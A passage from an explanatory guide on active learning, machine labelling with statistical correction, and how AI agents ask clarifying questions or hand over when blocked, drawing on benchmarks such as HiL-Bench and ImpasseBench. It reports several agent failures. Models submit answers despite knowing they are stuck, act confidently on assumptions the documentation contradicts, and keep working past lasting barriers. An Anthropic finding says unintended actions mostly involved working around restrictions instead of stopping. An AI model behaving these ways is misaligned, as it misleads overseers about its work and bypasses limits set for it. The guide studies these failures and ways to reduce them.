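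In controlled comparisons, the benefit of selecting examples rather than labelling random ones varies widely. *LLM on a Budget* (2025) trained small classifiers on public comments. One reached 90 per cent accuracy with 875 selected labels, compared with 2,075 random ones, and another needed 2,250 selected labels instead of more than 6,275 random ones. In *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), random selection still trailed at the largest labelling budgets on one tabular dataset, but was hardly behind on some image datasets.

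Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, compared active learning with other remedies for scarce labels on three image datasets. Active learning raised average accuracy by only 1 to 4 per cent over random selection. Pretraining, or adding altered copies of the labelled images, raised it by up to 60 per cent. Some selection methods still added a little accuracy when combined with these remedies, and margin selection and BADGE were among those that did so consistently. Core-set often did no better than random selection.

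Larger labelling budgets also shrink the advantage over random selection. In *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026), random selection needed 1,600 examples to reach 90 per cent of full-data performance on one task, fewer than any other method. No selection rule is reliable in every setting. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, cites a test of seven rules on environmental recordings in which margin selection, one of the methods Werner and colleagues found reliable, was the only one that never beat random selection.

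The complaint company has little at stake, since even a 60 per cent saving on 2,000 labels at $0.50 each is worth only $600. The saving would matter far more if the labels needed an engineer. *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (Senthilkumar and Menzies, 2025) cites rates of 10 to 20 careful labels an hour from software experts, or $3 to $6 a label at $60 an hour. In that kind of work, active learning did beat random selection. *Can AI be Easy?* (Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly, 2026) reports that an 80-line program got within 5 to 15 per cent of the best reference result using fewer than 100 labels, although the tasks involved tuning software and projects, not reading text.

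### The cold start

Uncertainty selection relies on uncertainty estimates that roughly reflect where the model is weak, and a model trained on very few labels doesn't produce them. *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) notes that uncertainty selection can be substantially worse than random selection in this situation, known as a cold start. A lopsided first batch can also bias later choices, according to *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026).

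The best rule therefore changes as labels accumulate. Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi tracked this change in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026), using CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object. Up to about 5,000 labels, picking typical examples from dense clusters worked best, by about 2 per cent in accuracy. From there to about 25,000, methods that spread their choices widely did well, and after that uncertainty selection became effective. The changeovers come earlier on simpler data and with pretrained models, so these counts don't transfer to other tasks.

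Small tests on medical scans gave similar results. In *From Cold Start to Active Learning* (2026), using clustering to choose scans led to an overlap score of 0.956 with the correct outline, compared with 0.941 for entropy and 0.922 for random selection. The budgets were around 16 scans, so the gaps could easily change with another set.

With 4,000 labels and two classes, the complaint agent is probably past its cold start. A new product would cause another cold start for complaints about that product, and the agent should then begin by asking people to label typical examples. A language model could also label a provisional first batch, as Xia and colleagues suggest.

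### The pull towards outliers

Uncertainty selection keeps choosing ambiguous complaints. A complaint such as "As I told your colleague on the phone, it's happened again" will always get a high entropy score, but labelling it won't help the classifier.

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight selection methods with five models on four datasets of questions about pictures, and none reliably beat random selection. The methods kept choosing questions the models could not learn, such as ones that required outside knowledge or reading text in the image. When the researchers removed these questions from the pool, active learning became more efficient. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) found similarly poor results when models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and examined the same cause.

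The remedy is harder to apply in practice than in the experiment. Karamcheti and colleagues found the outliers by tracking training on examples they already had answers for, but the complaint agent has no answers for its unlabelled pool. It can instead give staff a "can't tell from the text" button and then avoid complaints similar to the ones they mark that way. Reserving perhaps a quarter of each batch for randomly chosen complaints would also limit the loss if the selection rule picks unhelpful examples.

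### Letting a language model label most of them

A language model can now label the whole pool of examples for less than people would charge to label a small part of it. In *Hands-On Tutorial*, Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues (2024) call it hybrid labelling when the model labels the simple items and people label the complex ones. The usual way to divide the items, according to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), is by the model's confidence.

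Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared human and machine labels. They trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments and tested them against the majority view of human labellers. Human labels for 3,800 comments cost $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments in the pool for $28. On three of four base models, the machine-labelled data produced the better classifier, with an F1 score of 0.771 against 0.726 on one of them (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms). On the fourth, the human labels did better, at 0.740 against 0.718. Much of the machine's advantage came from having more labels. When both sources supplied 3,800, the machine labels were clearly better on one base model and about level with the human labels on the other three.

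In this study, the four active learning methods ended with results close to those of random selection, whichever source supplied the labels. Hakimi and colleagues had already filtered the pool for comments about immigration, which may have provided much of the benefit that selection normally brings.

The wording of the labelling question mattered more than which comments were selected. GPT-5.2 marked 30.2 per cent of comments as hostile when asked one broad question, but 21.8 per cent when asked first whether a comment concerned immigrants and then whether it portrayed them negatively. With 3,800 labels, the two-question version produced better classifiers on every base model.

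Labelling all 196,000 complaints with GPT-5.2 would cost about $210 at its price per comment, or somewhat more because complaints are longer than the comments. Prices for human labelling vary widely. Hakimi and colleagues paid about 8 cents a label. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports 41 cents, which rose to 93 cents after the researchers discarded the work of unreliable labellers.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two uncertainty thresholds to decide who labels each item. A fast model labels items below the first threshold, a slower reasoning model labels those between the two, and people label the rest. To choose the thresholds, the method collects human labels for a random sample, estimates the error rate for each possible pair and adds a margin for chance. It then takes the cheapest pair that stays under a set error limit. With a 5 per cent limit and 500 sampled complaints,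 a pair that produced 15 errors would pass (3.0 per cent, or 4.3 with the margin), but one that produced 20 would not (4.0, or 5.4 with the margin). On a set of mathematics problems, the method kept errors below 5 per cent and cost 79 per cent less than using experts for everything. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a similar three-way division in a production e-commerce system.

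As with escalation thresholds, the complaint company needs a separate error limit for urgent complaints. If 15 per cent of complaints are urgent, a system could miss a third of them and still have an overall error rate of 5 per cent.

### Errors that never reach a person

Suppose a customer writes that the kitchen smells of rotten eggs. Many people describe a gas leak this way, but the language model labels it a complaint about food waste and marks it not urgent with 0.97 confidence. Because the confidence is so high, the confidence rule doesn't send the message to staff and uncertainty selection doesn't choose it for labeling. The classifier then trains on the wrong label and makes the same mistake.

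Hakimi and colleagues found that training classifiers on machine labels increases the share of their errors made with high confidence. When people supplied the labels, 2 to 14 per cent of errors had confidence above 0.90. The share was 11 to 30 per cent with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21 to 39 per cent with labels from Qwen3.5, an open model. A rule that sends only predictions below 0.90 to a person would miss all of these high-confidence errors.

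A second language model is a weak safeguard because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not solve the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested 46 science questions and found six that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got wrong.

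People therefore need to check some of the confident labels, chosen at random. If staff check 300 and find no mistakes, the company can be 95 per cent sure that fewer than 1 per cent are wrong. With 45,000 confident labels, there could still be up to 450 errors, so the company may want a larger sample of complaints that mention smells, smoke or water. Staff should not see the machine's answer first. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites evidence that people shown a model's label tend to defer to it, without working any faster.

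### Why the test set must be random

The 400 new test complaints need to be drawn at random and labeled by people, even if the agent selects every training example and a machine labels most of them. Testing only on complaints the classifier is uncertain about would make it look far worse than it is, and testing only on those it is confident about would make it look better. With machine labels, the test would measure agreement with the machine, so if the classifier had learned from the machine to ignore the smell of rotten eggs, the test would count those errors as correct.

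Random samples contain few urgent complaints. The agent can include more by sampling flagged complaints at a higher rate, as long as it records that rate and gives each flagged complaint proportionately less weight in the result. Hakimi and colleagues added extra comments that GPT-5.2 had flagged to their test set. They acknowledge that the absolute scores could differ on an independent sample, but they expect the ranking of human and machine labels to stay the same.

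### Correcting the machine's count

Random human labels can also correct totals that come from machine labels. Suppose the company wants to know what share of 50,000 complaints were urgent, so that it can plan staffing. The language model marks 12.0 per cent as urgent. Staff then label 500 of the complaints, drawn at random. They mark 15.0 per cent of these as urgent, and the model marks 12.4 per cent. On the sample, the model's figure is 2.6 points too low, so the corrected estimate is

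$$12.0\% + (15.0\% - 12.4\%) = 14.6\%$$

This is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For any average, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)$$

where $f$ is the model's label, $Y$ the human one, $N$ the size of the large set and $n$ the size of the human-labelled sample. The company could simply use the staff's 15.0 per cent, but the model flagged slightly more complaints in the sample than in the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a few too many urgent ones.

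The corrected figure is also more precise. Suppose the model missed 21 urgent complaints in the sample and wrongly flagged 8. The 95 per cent confidence interval is then 12.5 to 16.7 per cent, compared with 11.9 to 18.1 per cent from the human labels alone. Staff would have to label about 1,090 complaints to match that precision without the model. The correction adds about 1,300 urgent complaints to the model's total, but doesn't identify which complaints the model missed.

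*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method's assumptions. The human-labelled sample must come from the same population as the rest of the complaints, which rules out using those that active learning selected. The model must not have trained on those 500 labels, or its errors will look too small and the interval will be too narrow. The model also needs complete inputs for every complaint. The method treats the human labels as correct, so a mistake that staff make consistently will bias the estimate.

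The model can be biased without invalidating the result, but it has to be reasonably accurate to help. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone would. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the predictions by a weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the company gets 14.6 per cent, and at $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the model and gets 15.0 per cent. A well-chosen weight protects against a bad model. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that using the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers can improve precision further.

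Skipping the correction is risky even with a huge number of machine labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) analysed 13 million machine labels across 37 research tasks and found that 100 human labels were better than 100,000 machine labels at avoiding false findings.

### When to stop labelling

Of the 33 projects in Romberg and colleagues' survey, 39 per cent stopped labelling when the budget ran out and 30 per cent stopped after testing the model on held-out human labels. Only 12 per cent used an algorithmic stopping rule. One common algorithmic rule compares successive models on a fixed set of unlabelled complaints and stops once their predictions barely change. It needs no extra labels, but it can also stop labelling when the classifier is consistently wrong about rotten eggs. *Impact of Batch Size on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2018) shows that the rule's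 settings should depend on batch size, because larger batches give the agent fewer chances to stop.

At the company's prices, a batch of 200 labels has to cut the error rate by 0.05 percentage points to pay for itself within a year. No affordable test set could detect so small a change, since even with 800 test complaints the measured error rate typically varies by about 1.1 points. The agent should therefore judge the trend over several batches and ignore a single flat or disappointing result. It should fit that trend to results from the selected batches, because a learning curve measured on random subsets shows only how much randomly chosen labels help.

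### When labellers disagree

Active learning sends people the hardest examples, which are often the ones they disagree about. Hakimi and colleagues' labellers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had split a single broad question in two because it scored just 0.175 on a similar scale in a pilot. An expert who relabelled 120 comments matched the majority on 88 per cent of them, and on 96 per cent of those where the labellers had been unanimous.

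Paying for several opinions on every complaint would be wasteful. Hakimi and colleagues used one labeller for each training comment and at least three for each test comment, so the extra money went to the test comments, where a wrong label does most harm. For the complaint company, two more opinions on each of the 400 new test complaints would cost $400. When labellers disagree, the agent can also record the split instead of choosing one label, so that two votes out of three for "urgent" become a 0.67 chance of being urgent. Hakimi and colleagues also tested their classifiers in a way that accounted for such splits, and the comparison between human and machine labels gave the same result.

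More votes don't help if staff are working from different definitions. If they keep disagreeing about complaints in which a customer threatens to close an account, the agent should stop asking them to label those complaints and ask the manager for a rule. The rule would settle all of these complaints, including the ones already labelled.

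## Asking questions when instructions are incomplete

An agent can often find a missing rule by reading its instructions, before repeated disagreement among labellers reveals it. Suppose the manager tells the complaint agent to retrain the classifier. Nobody has defined "urgent", and the company's two relevant documents disagree. Under the service handbook, any loss of heating is urgent, but under a newer winter policy it is urgent only if the household includes a child or someone over 70. Neither document mentions threats to close an account.

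### Looking before asking

The agent can fill some gaps in its instructions by itself. It can look up how the database stores dates, and it can run an experiment to see which of two text formats gives a lower error. But it can't look up or test which of the two policies applies, because it has already read both and the choice belongs to the company.

An agent can reasonably resolve an ambiguity without asking if it can point to a passage, record or result that rules out every answer but one. Evidence that only makes one answer more likely isn't enough. For example, if a winter policy conflicts with an older rule in the handbook, the dates suggest that the policy replaced the rule, but the policy may apply only from November to March.

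*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar test in a procedure for coding agents. The agent lists many possible questions, each with two plausible answers. It drops any question that doesn't affect what the program must do. It also drops any question that the instructions already answer, but it has to cite the relevant text. For each remaining question, the agent writes three programs under each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if the two answers lead to reliably different outputs on at least one input.

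The complaint agent can save work by having a language model label the 400 test complaints under each heating rule and counting the labels that change. If one changes, the agent should pick a rule and note it. If 24 change, the choice of rule affects 6 per cent of complaints, or about 12,000 a year, so asking about it is well worth five minutes of the manager's time.

Fang and colleagues tested their procedure on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, with at most five questions per task. When prompted only to ask if necessary, GPT-5.5 asked 15 per cent of the questions it needed to ask, and 59 per cent of the questions it asked were useful. With the procedure, it asked 37 per cent of the questions it needed to, and 50 per cent of its questions were useful. In a test on a smaller model, removing the check for an existing answer reduced the share of useful questions from 36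 to 26 per cent, a larger drop than removing either of the other two checks caused. This suggests that agents could have answered many of their wasted questions by reading.

### Gaps that appear after work begins

The manager may not know that the two policies conflict, and the agent won't detect the conflict until it has opened both. Other gaps appear even later. For example, the agent might find that two call centres used different scales in the same "priority" column.

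*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* measured how much finding gaps depends on this exploration. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 per cent of the gaps when it could inspect the database and its documentation, but 11 per cent when it could read only the task description. Detection fell least for contradictions, because the description often contained both conflicting statements.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did worse when they could ask questions while coding. The researchers built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs, with a language model playing the client. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49 per cent of the tasks when it had to finish its questions before writing code, and 26 per cent when it could also ask along the way. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 39 and 13 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that agents confuse late answers with assumptions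 already built into the code, but did not test this directly.

The two findings are compatible because the agents in *SWE-Clar* could inspect the project's files before asking anything. An agent should explore first, ask before it builds, and save later questions for gaps it can find only by building. The complaint agent would read both policies and a few hundred complaints before asking its first question.

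### How HiL-Bench tests asking

HiL-Bench is a set of 300 tasks built by the AI data company Scale AI. Half involve changing real software projects, and the other half involve writing a database query to answer a question in ordinary English. Annotators edited each task to include three to five blockers, 1,131 in all. A blocker is anything the agent cannot resolve on its own, including faults that need outside repair, but the ones in HiL-Bench are all gaps in information.

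| Type | Share of blockers | Example in HiL-Bench | Equivalent for the complaint agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | Count the "quick pit stops", with no time limit given | No rule on threats to close an account |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | "Early days of the platform" could mean almost any period | "Recent complaints" could mean last month's or last year's |
| Contradiction | 22% | A request about northern California schools names southern ones | The handbook and the winter policy disagree |

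Each blocker had to be realistic, essential to the task and practically impossible to guess. Annotators could not hide a common default such as three retries, because an experienced engineer would guess it. Scale AI kept a task only if models almost always failed it without help and at least one model usually passed it when given all the answers.

The "human" in the benchmark is a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a list of the task's blockers and their answers. If a question targets a listed blocker, the model returns the stored answer; otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". In a check against human judgements, it recognised 91 per cent of valid questions and wrongly rejected the rest. The designers then added alternative phrasings to the tasks where it did worst.

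The main score, Ask-F1, combines precision $P$, the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, with recall $R$, the share of blockers it resolves:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that resolves four of them by asking 50 questions has a precision of 8 per cent and a recall of 80 per cent, for a score of 14.5 per cent. If it resolves the same four with five questions, it scores 80 per cent. If it asks one question that resolves a blocker and then stops, it scores 33 per cent. All three agents would fail the task, because passing requires resolving every blocker.

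### What the models got wrong

The table shows the results on database tasks. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
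| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |

The same models passed 67 to 85 per cent of software tasks with full information and 1 to 9 per cent when they had to ask for missing details. The designers think that models know so much about ordinary programming practice that they make a plausible guess instead of asking.

The drop is steep partly because an attempt fails if the agent misses even one blocker. If an agent has a 61 per cent chance of finding each of four blockers, independently, it finds all four in about 14 per cent of attempts. With three attempts, it succeeds at least once about 36 per cent of the time, close to Claude's 39.3 per cent. An agent that notices most of the gaps in a company's instructions could therefore still build the wrong classifier most of the time.

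The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected missing information, and they acted confidently on wrong assumptions. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote a query using the column "economic_resilience", even though the documentation stated that it did not exist in the live database. Gemini asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task, for about four blockers, but many of its questions were too broad to get an answer.

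Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short article announcing the benchmark, reports that Claude did this in 45 per cent of its "alignment failures", in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up. That figure comes from 20 database failures in runs where Claude had nobody to ask. When it could ask, the figure was still 40 per cent, also from 20 failures.

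Newer models score much higher. As of December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 leads the *HiL-Bench* leaderboard with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3. The paper reported 24 per cent for Opus across both kinds of task, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

Even so, current models stop asking too early. In *SWE-Clar*, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 per cent of tasks without asking questions, 49 per cent when it asked them and 75 per cent when given the full requirements. The nine models tested could ask as many questions as they liked, but they typically stopped when the client had fully explained only 34 to 54 per cent of the hidden requirements.

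### Training and instructions

Scale AI also trained Qwen3 32B, a small open model, to ask better questions using reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher reward. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also gained points equal to the share of blockers it had found. With four blockers, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15 per cent chance of being on target. A company with a busy manager would want a heavier penalty for irrelevant questions.

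Elfeki and colleagues report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and that pass rates rose too. Training on one kind of task also improved asking on the other, which suggests the model learned something general about noticing gaps in instructions. Each kind had only 30 test tasks, so the exact gains are uncertain.

Better instructions can also help, but the same wording doesn't work for every agent. A follow-up paper, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026), ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. With default settings, Codex passed 7 per cent of the tasks and Claude Code 3 per cent. The best customised instructions raised Codex to 53 per cent but Claude Code only to 15 per cent.

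When Codex was told that it must ask questions and would fail otherwise, its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Given the same wording, Claude Code asked only about one more question than before. Forbidding Claude Code to infer answers from the existing code helped it more. That rule suits HiL-Bench, where the answers are never in the code, but not the complaint agent, which would have to ask an engineer about things it could check itself. Requiring that agent to cite its evidence, as Fang and colleagues do, would let it keep using what it finds.

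### What the benchmark leaves out

Every task in HiL-Bench requires the agent to ask questions, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent refrains from asking when its instructions are complete. Precision penalises irrelevant questions, but an agent that assumed every task had gaps would be right every time. The 80 tasks with complete instructions that Fang and colleagues used are a better test of whether an agent avoids unnecessary questions.

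The simulated human is also less helpful than a real one in some respects. If the complaint agent asked "What counts as urgent?", a manager would probably explain several rules at once. HiL-Bench's simulated human might reject the question as too broad, and it matches a multi-part question to at most one blocker. This makes some reasonable questions look worse than they are.

In other respects it is too helpful, because it answers at once, is always available and has exactly one correct answer to each valid question. The complaints manager may be on holiday, or may have to ask someone else which policy applies.

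### Asking often and asking badly

Usage data seems more favourable. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on those tasks as on the simplest ones, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty.

These figures only count questions. Calculating recall, the share of gaps the agent asked about, would also require the number of gaps, which Anthropic did not measure. Suppose that in 100 turns of complex work, 30 contain a gap that only the user can fill. The agent asks a question in 16 turns, 8 of them about a real gap, and the user interrupts in 7. The agent has asked more than twice as often as the user interrupted, but half its questions were unnecessary and it missed 22 of the 30 gaps.

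Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Its data also suggests that Claude sometimes fails to notice missing information. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), and Claude could presumably have asked for some of that context first. But the people in Anthropic's study could see what the agent was doing and step in, while an agent in HiL-Bench gets only the help it requests. An agent that works overnight is in much the same position, so how often it asks questions during the day should not reassure its owner.

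### Writing questions people can answer

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from software bug reports and let models ask for them before another agent attempted the repair. The agent fixed 22.4 per cent of the bugs when no questions were asked and 41.6 per cent when it had the full report. When GPT-5 asked the questions, the agent fixed 35.6 per cent after an average of 5.1 questions. With a much smaller model, trained to ask relevant questions that people could answer, it fixed 36.8 per cent after an average of 3.0.

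When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left answerability out of the training, the success rate fell to 24.4 per cent, barely higher than when the agent asked nothing. They found that people can more easily answer questions about things they can see or copy, such as an error message or a version number, than about a program's internal workings. The complaint agent should therefore ask the manager "Is a healthy 40-year-old without heating in January urgent?" rather than "How should I weight the urgent class?"

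### Batches, defaults and unaffected work

Once the agent has explored, it can put its questions in one message, so that the manager is interrupted only once:

> I need two decisions by Thursday, before I retrain the classifier.
>
> 1. The handbook counts any loss of heating as urgent. The winter policy counts it only for households with a child or someone over 70. Which applies? This changes 24 of the 400 test labels.
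> 2. Is a threat to close an account urgent? Neither document covers this. It changes 6 labels.
>
> Until you reply, I'll follow the winter policy in test runs, because it is newer, and treat these threats as not urgent. I won't change the classifier in service. Meanwhile, I'm removing duplicate complaints and repairing the date column.

An agent should send questions together only if the answer to one won't make another unnecessary. Fang and colleagues have their agent recheck its remaining questions after every answer. When they removed this step, the share of useful questions fell from 36 to 21 per cent, the largest drop from removing any step. If the handbook and the winter policy disagreed on five points, the complaint agent should first ask which document takes precedence, since the answer could settle all five.

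The message also gives a default answer to each question. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which examines how research agents handle vague requests, sorts their responses into asking, proceeding on a stated assumption, and showing no sign of having noticed the vagueness. Asking with a default combines the first two, and the manager can correct the default in a few words. The default has to be in the message because nobody will find an assumption buried in the agent's log.

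If the agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the winter policy applies, starting a $300 training run before the manager replies would waste $90 on average, so it is worth doing only if waiting would cost more. For anything that affects customers, the safer default is to treat every loss of heating as urgent, even if the agent thinks the narrower rule is more likely, because reading a complaint early does less harm than leaving a family without heat. If the manager doesn't reply, the agent still can't do anything that needs approval.

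The agent can often avoid this risk by doing other work first. The manager's answers to the two questions affect at most 30 of the 400 test labels, so more than nine in ten complaints keep the same label whatever the manager decides. While it waits, the agent can clean all the data and test its code on the unaffected complaints. If it runs out of such work before the manager replies, and a wrong default would have serious consequences, it should pause that job and say what it is waiting for.

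When the agent gets an answer, it should check that it has understood it. In *SWE-Clar*, models still gave wrong answers on 3 to 6 per cent of the requirements that the client had fully explained, and incomplete answers on another 2 to 15 per cent. The complaint agent can apply the manager's rule to ten real complaints, including some borderline ones, and ask whether the labels look right. It should then add the rule and the examples to the labelling instructions, so neither the staff nor the next agent has to ask again.

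## Stopping and handing over when the agent is stuck

An agent can still get stuck even when the manager answers its questions clearly. Suppose the database starts refusing the complaint agent's connections three hours into a ten-hour training run. If the database is restarting, the agent only has to wait. If someone has withdrawn the agent's access, retrying won't help, and an engineer has to step in.

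An agent often can't tell from one failed connection whether the fault is temporary. The type of error helps, because a connection that timed out may well work a minute later, while a refused password will probably fail again. The agent can also check whether other services respond and whether its account still has permission to read the data. Retrying helps too, since each failure makes a temporary fault less likely.

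### A benchmark of blocked tasks

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents make this distinction. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, contains 102 software repair tasks from ten Python projects. It uses four groups of conditions, twelve in total, that interfere with the work.

| Group | Conditions in ImpasseBench | What the agent should do | Equivalent for the complaint agent |
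|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting barriers (6) | Read-only file system, no space to write, source code it can't read, source code it can't change, missing software package, execution service lost early on | Try permitted remedies, then ask for help | Someone has withdrawn its database access |
| Testing blocked (3) | Unreadable tests, damaged Python installation, execution service lost after an edit | Save useful work and state what is untested | The classifier is trained, but the test complaints are locked |
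| Temporary faults (2) | One failed call to Git, which tracks versions of the code, or two failed calls to the execution service | Retry and carry on | The database is restarting |
| Nothing to fix (1) | The reported bug is already gone | Check and report it | Someone has already removed the duplicate complaints |

An agent will fail on temporary faults if it hands over at the first error, and on lasting barriers if it never hands over.

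For each lasting barrier, the researchers specified what an agent must have observed to have enough evidence to ask for help. A program marked the first step at which a run met that standard. If the agent couldn't edit a file, for example, it also had to find that another account owned the file, or try to change the file's permissions and fail. If a package was missing, the agent had to try to import it and fail, then try to install or download it and fail. For a lost execution service, it needed three connection errors in a row, because the temporary version of that fault produces two before it clears. These standards suit the experiment, but three errors would not prove that a real outage was permanent.

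Chen and colleagues tested eight model configurations: Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, two sizes of Qwen3-Coder, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, and the Terra and Sol versions of GPT-5.6. Each configuration attempted the undamaged tasks and the applicable combinations of task and condition, both with and without a tool for handing over to a person. This produced 19,371 recorded runs of up to 80 steps each.

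### Handing over too late

Without the handover tool, 98.6 per cent of runs on lasting barriers gathered sufficient evidence, typically within the first ten steps. Even so, 33.5 per cent of runs used their whole budget. After the marked step, agents made another 39 tool calls on average. They could have stopped at any time by submitting their work as unverified, so the lack of the handover tool doesn't fully explain why they continued.

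Haiku used up its budget in 90 per cent of these runs and Kimi in 87 per cent, while neither GPT-5.6 model ever did. Coding ability doesn't explain the differences between models, since the smaller Qwen model repaired the fewest undamaged tasks but almost never used up its budget.

The handover tool ends the run and files a report asking for help. In pairs of runs, one with the tool and one without, where the agent gathered sufficient evidence in both, the tool cut the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent and the average number of further calls from 39 to 17.5. Agents with the tool gathered the evidence no sooner, but they acted on it more often. The tool came with an instruction to hand over lasting infrastructure problems, so the experiment can't separate their effects, though a company can easily provide both.

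Agents that keep going when stuck may also try unsafe workarounds. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude models. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's finding that most of these actions involved working around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Handing over too soon

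The tool also caused some premature handovers. In 816 runs where the execution service failed temporarily, agents handed over ten times, although the service recovered after two failed calls. Nine of the ten handovers came from GPT-5.6 Terra and one came from Kimi. All ten runs ended without a repair and failed the task.

In all ten runs, the agent first encountered the fault while using the file editor. The same two models encountered it that way in 14 other runs but kept working. All 14 produced a repair, and eight of the repairs passed the tests. In ten of the 14, the agent stopped using the editor and made its changes from the command line. An agent should therefore try another permitted tool, as well as the one that failed, before handing over.

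Premature handovers occurred in only 1.2 per cent of these runs, and the overall success rate barely changed. The time saved on lasting barriers is worth these few early handovers. On tasks with nothing to fix, agents responded correctly in about 11 per cent of runs with or without the tool. The complaint agent should therefore confirm that a reported problem still exists before changing anything.

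### A monitor for agents that don't ask

The smaller Qwen model used the handover tool in only 19.7 per cent of runs with lasting barriers. It usually submitted its work as unverified, so nobody received a clear request for help. Chen and colleagues therefore added a monitor, ordinary code that reads the agent's actions and their results, and tested it on 102 new tasks.

If the agent fails to edit a file, finds that another account owns it, and can't change the file's permissions, the monitor combines these three observations in a reminder. This prompts the agent to consider what work is still possible and includes a partly completed handover report. The agent still decides what to do. If it hands over, a script removes the fault and the agent resumes with its saved work.

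Across five kinds of lasting barrier, the monitor raised handovers from 16.3 to 42.5 per cent of runs, and successful repairs from 7.6 to 21.8 per cent. In both versions, the model completed about half the tasks once the script had removed the fault, much as it did on undamaged tasks. The improvement therefore came mainly from asking for help more often.

How much the monitor helped depended on the fault. When the agent couldn't change the source code, the monitor raised handovers from 4 to 79 out of 102 runs. When the execution service was lost, handovers didn't increase, going from 62 to 59, because the monitor sends no reminder for connection errors. Chen and colleagues left these errors out because repeated connection failures alone don't show whether an outage is long or short.

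On undamaged tasks, the success rate was 50.3 per cent without the monitor and 49.0 per cent with it. The monitor sent no reminders in those runs, so the difference is probably due to chance. However, the sample was too small to rule out a loss of more than three percentage points, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

### How many times to retry

In a further test by Chen and colleagues, the software automatically retried failed operations up to twice, after waits of one and two seconds, but only if they were harmless queries. If a failed operation might have changed something, the software checked whether the service was available and let the agent decide what to do next. The complaint agent needs the same caution. If the connection drops while it is adding 2,000 labels, some may already be in the database, and sending them again could create duplicates.

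In all 102 runs with a temporary service failure, the agents recovered within the three-attempt limit, but they had also recovered every time without it. The rule did not measurably increase task completion. Three attempts were enough because the researchers had made the fault last for two calls, whereas a real database might take ten minutes to restart.

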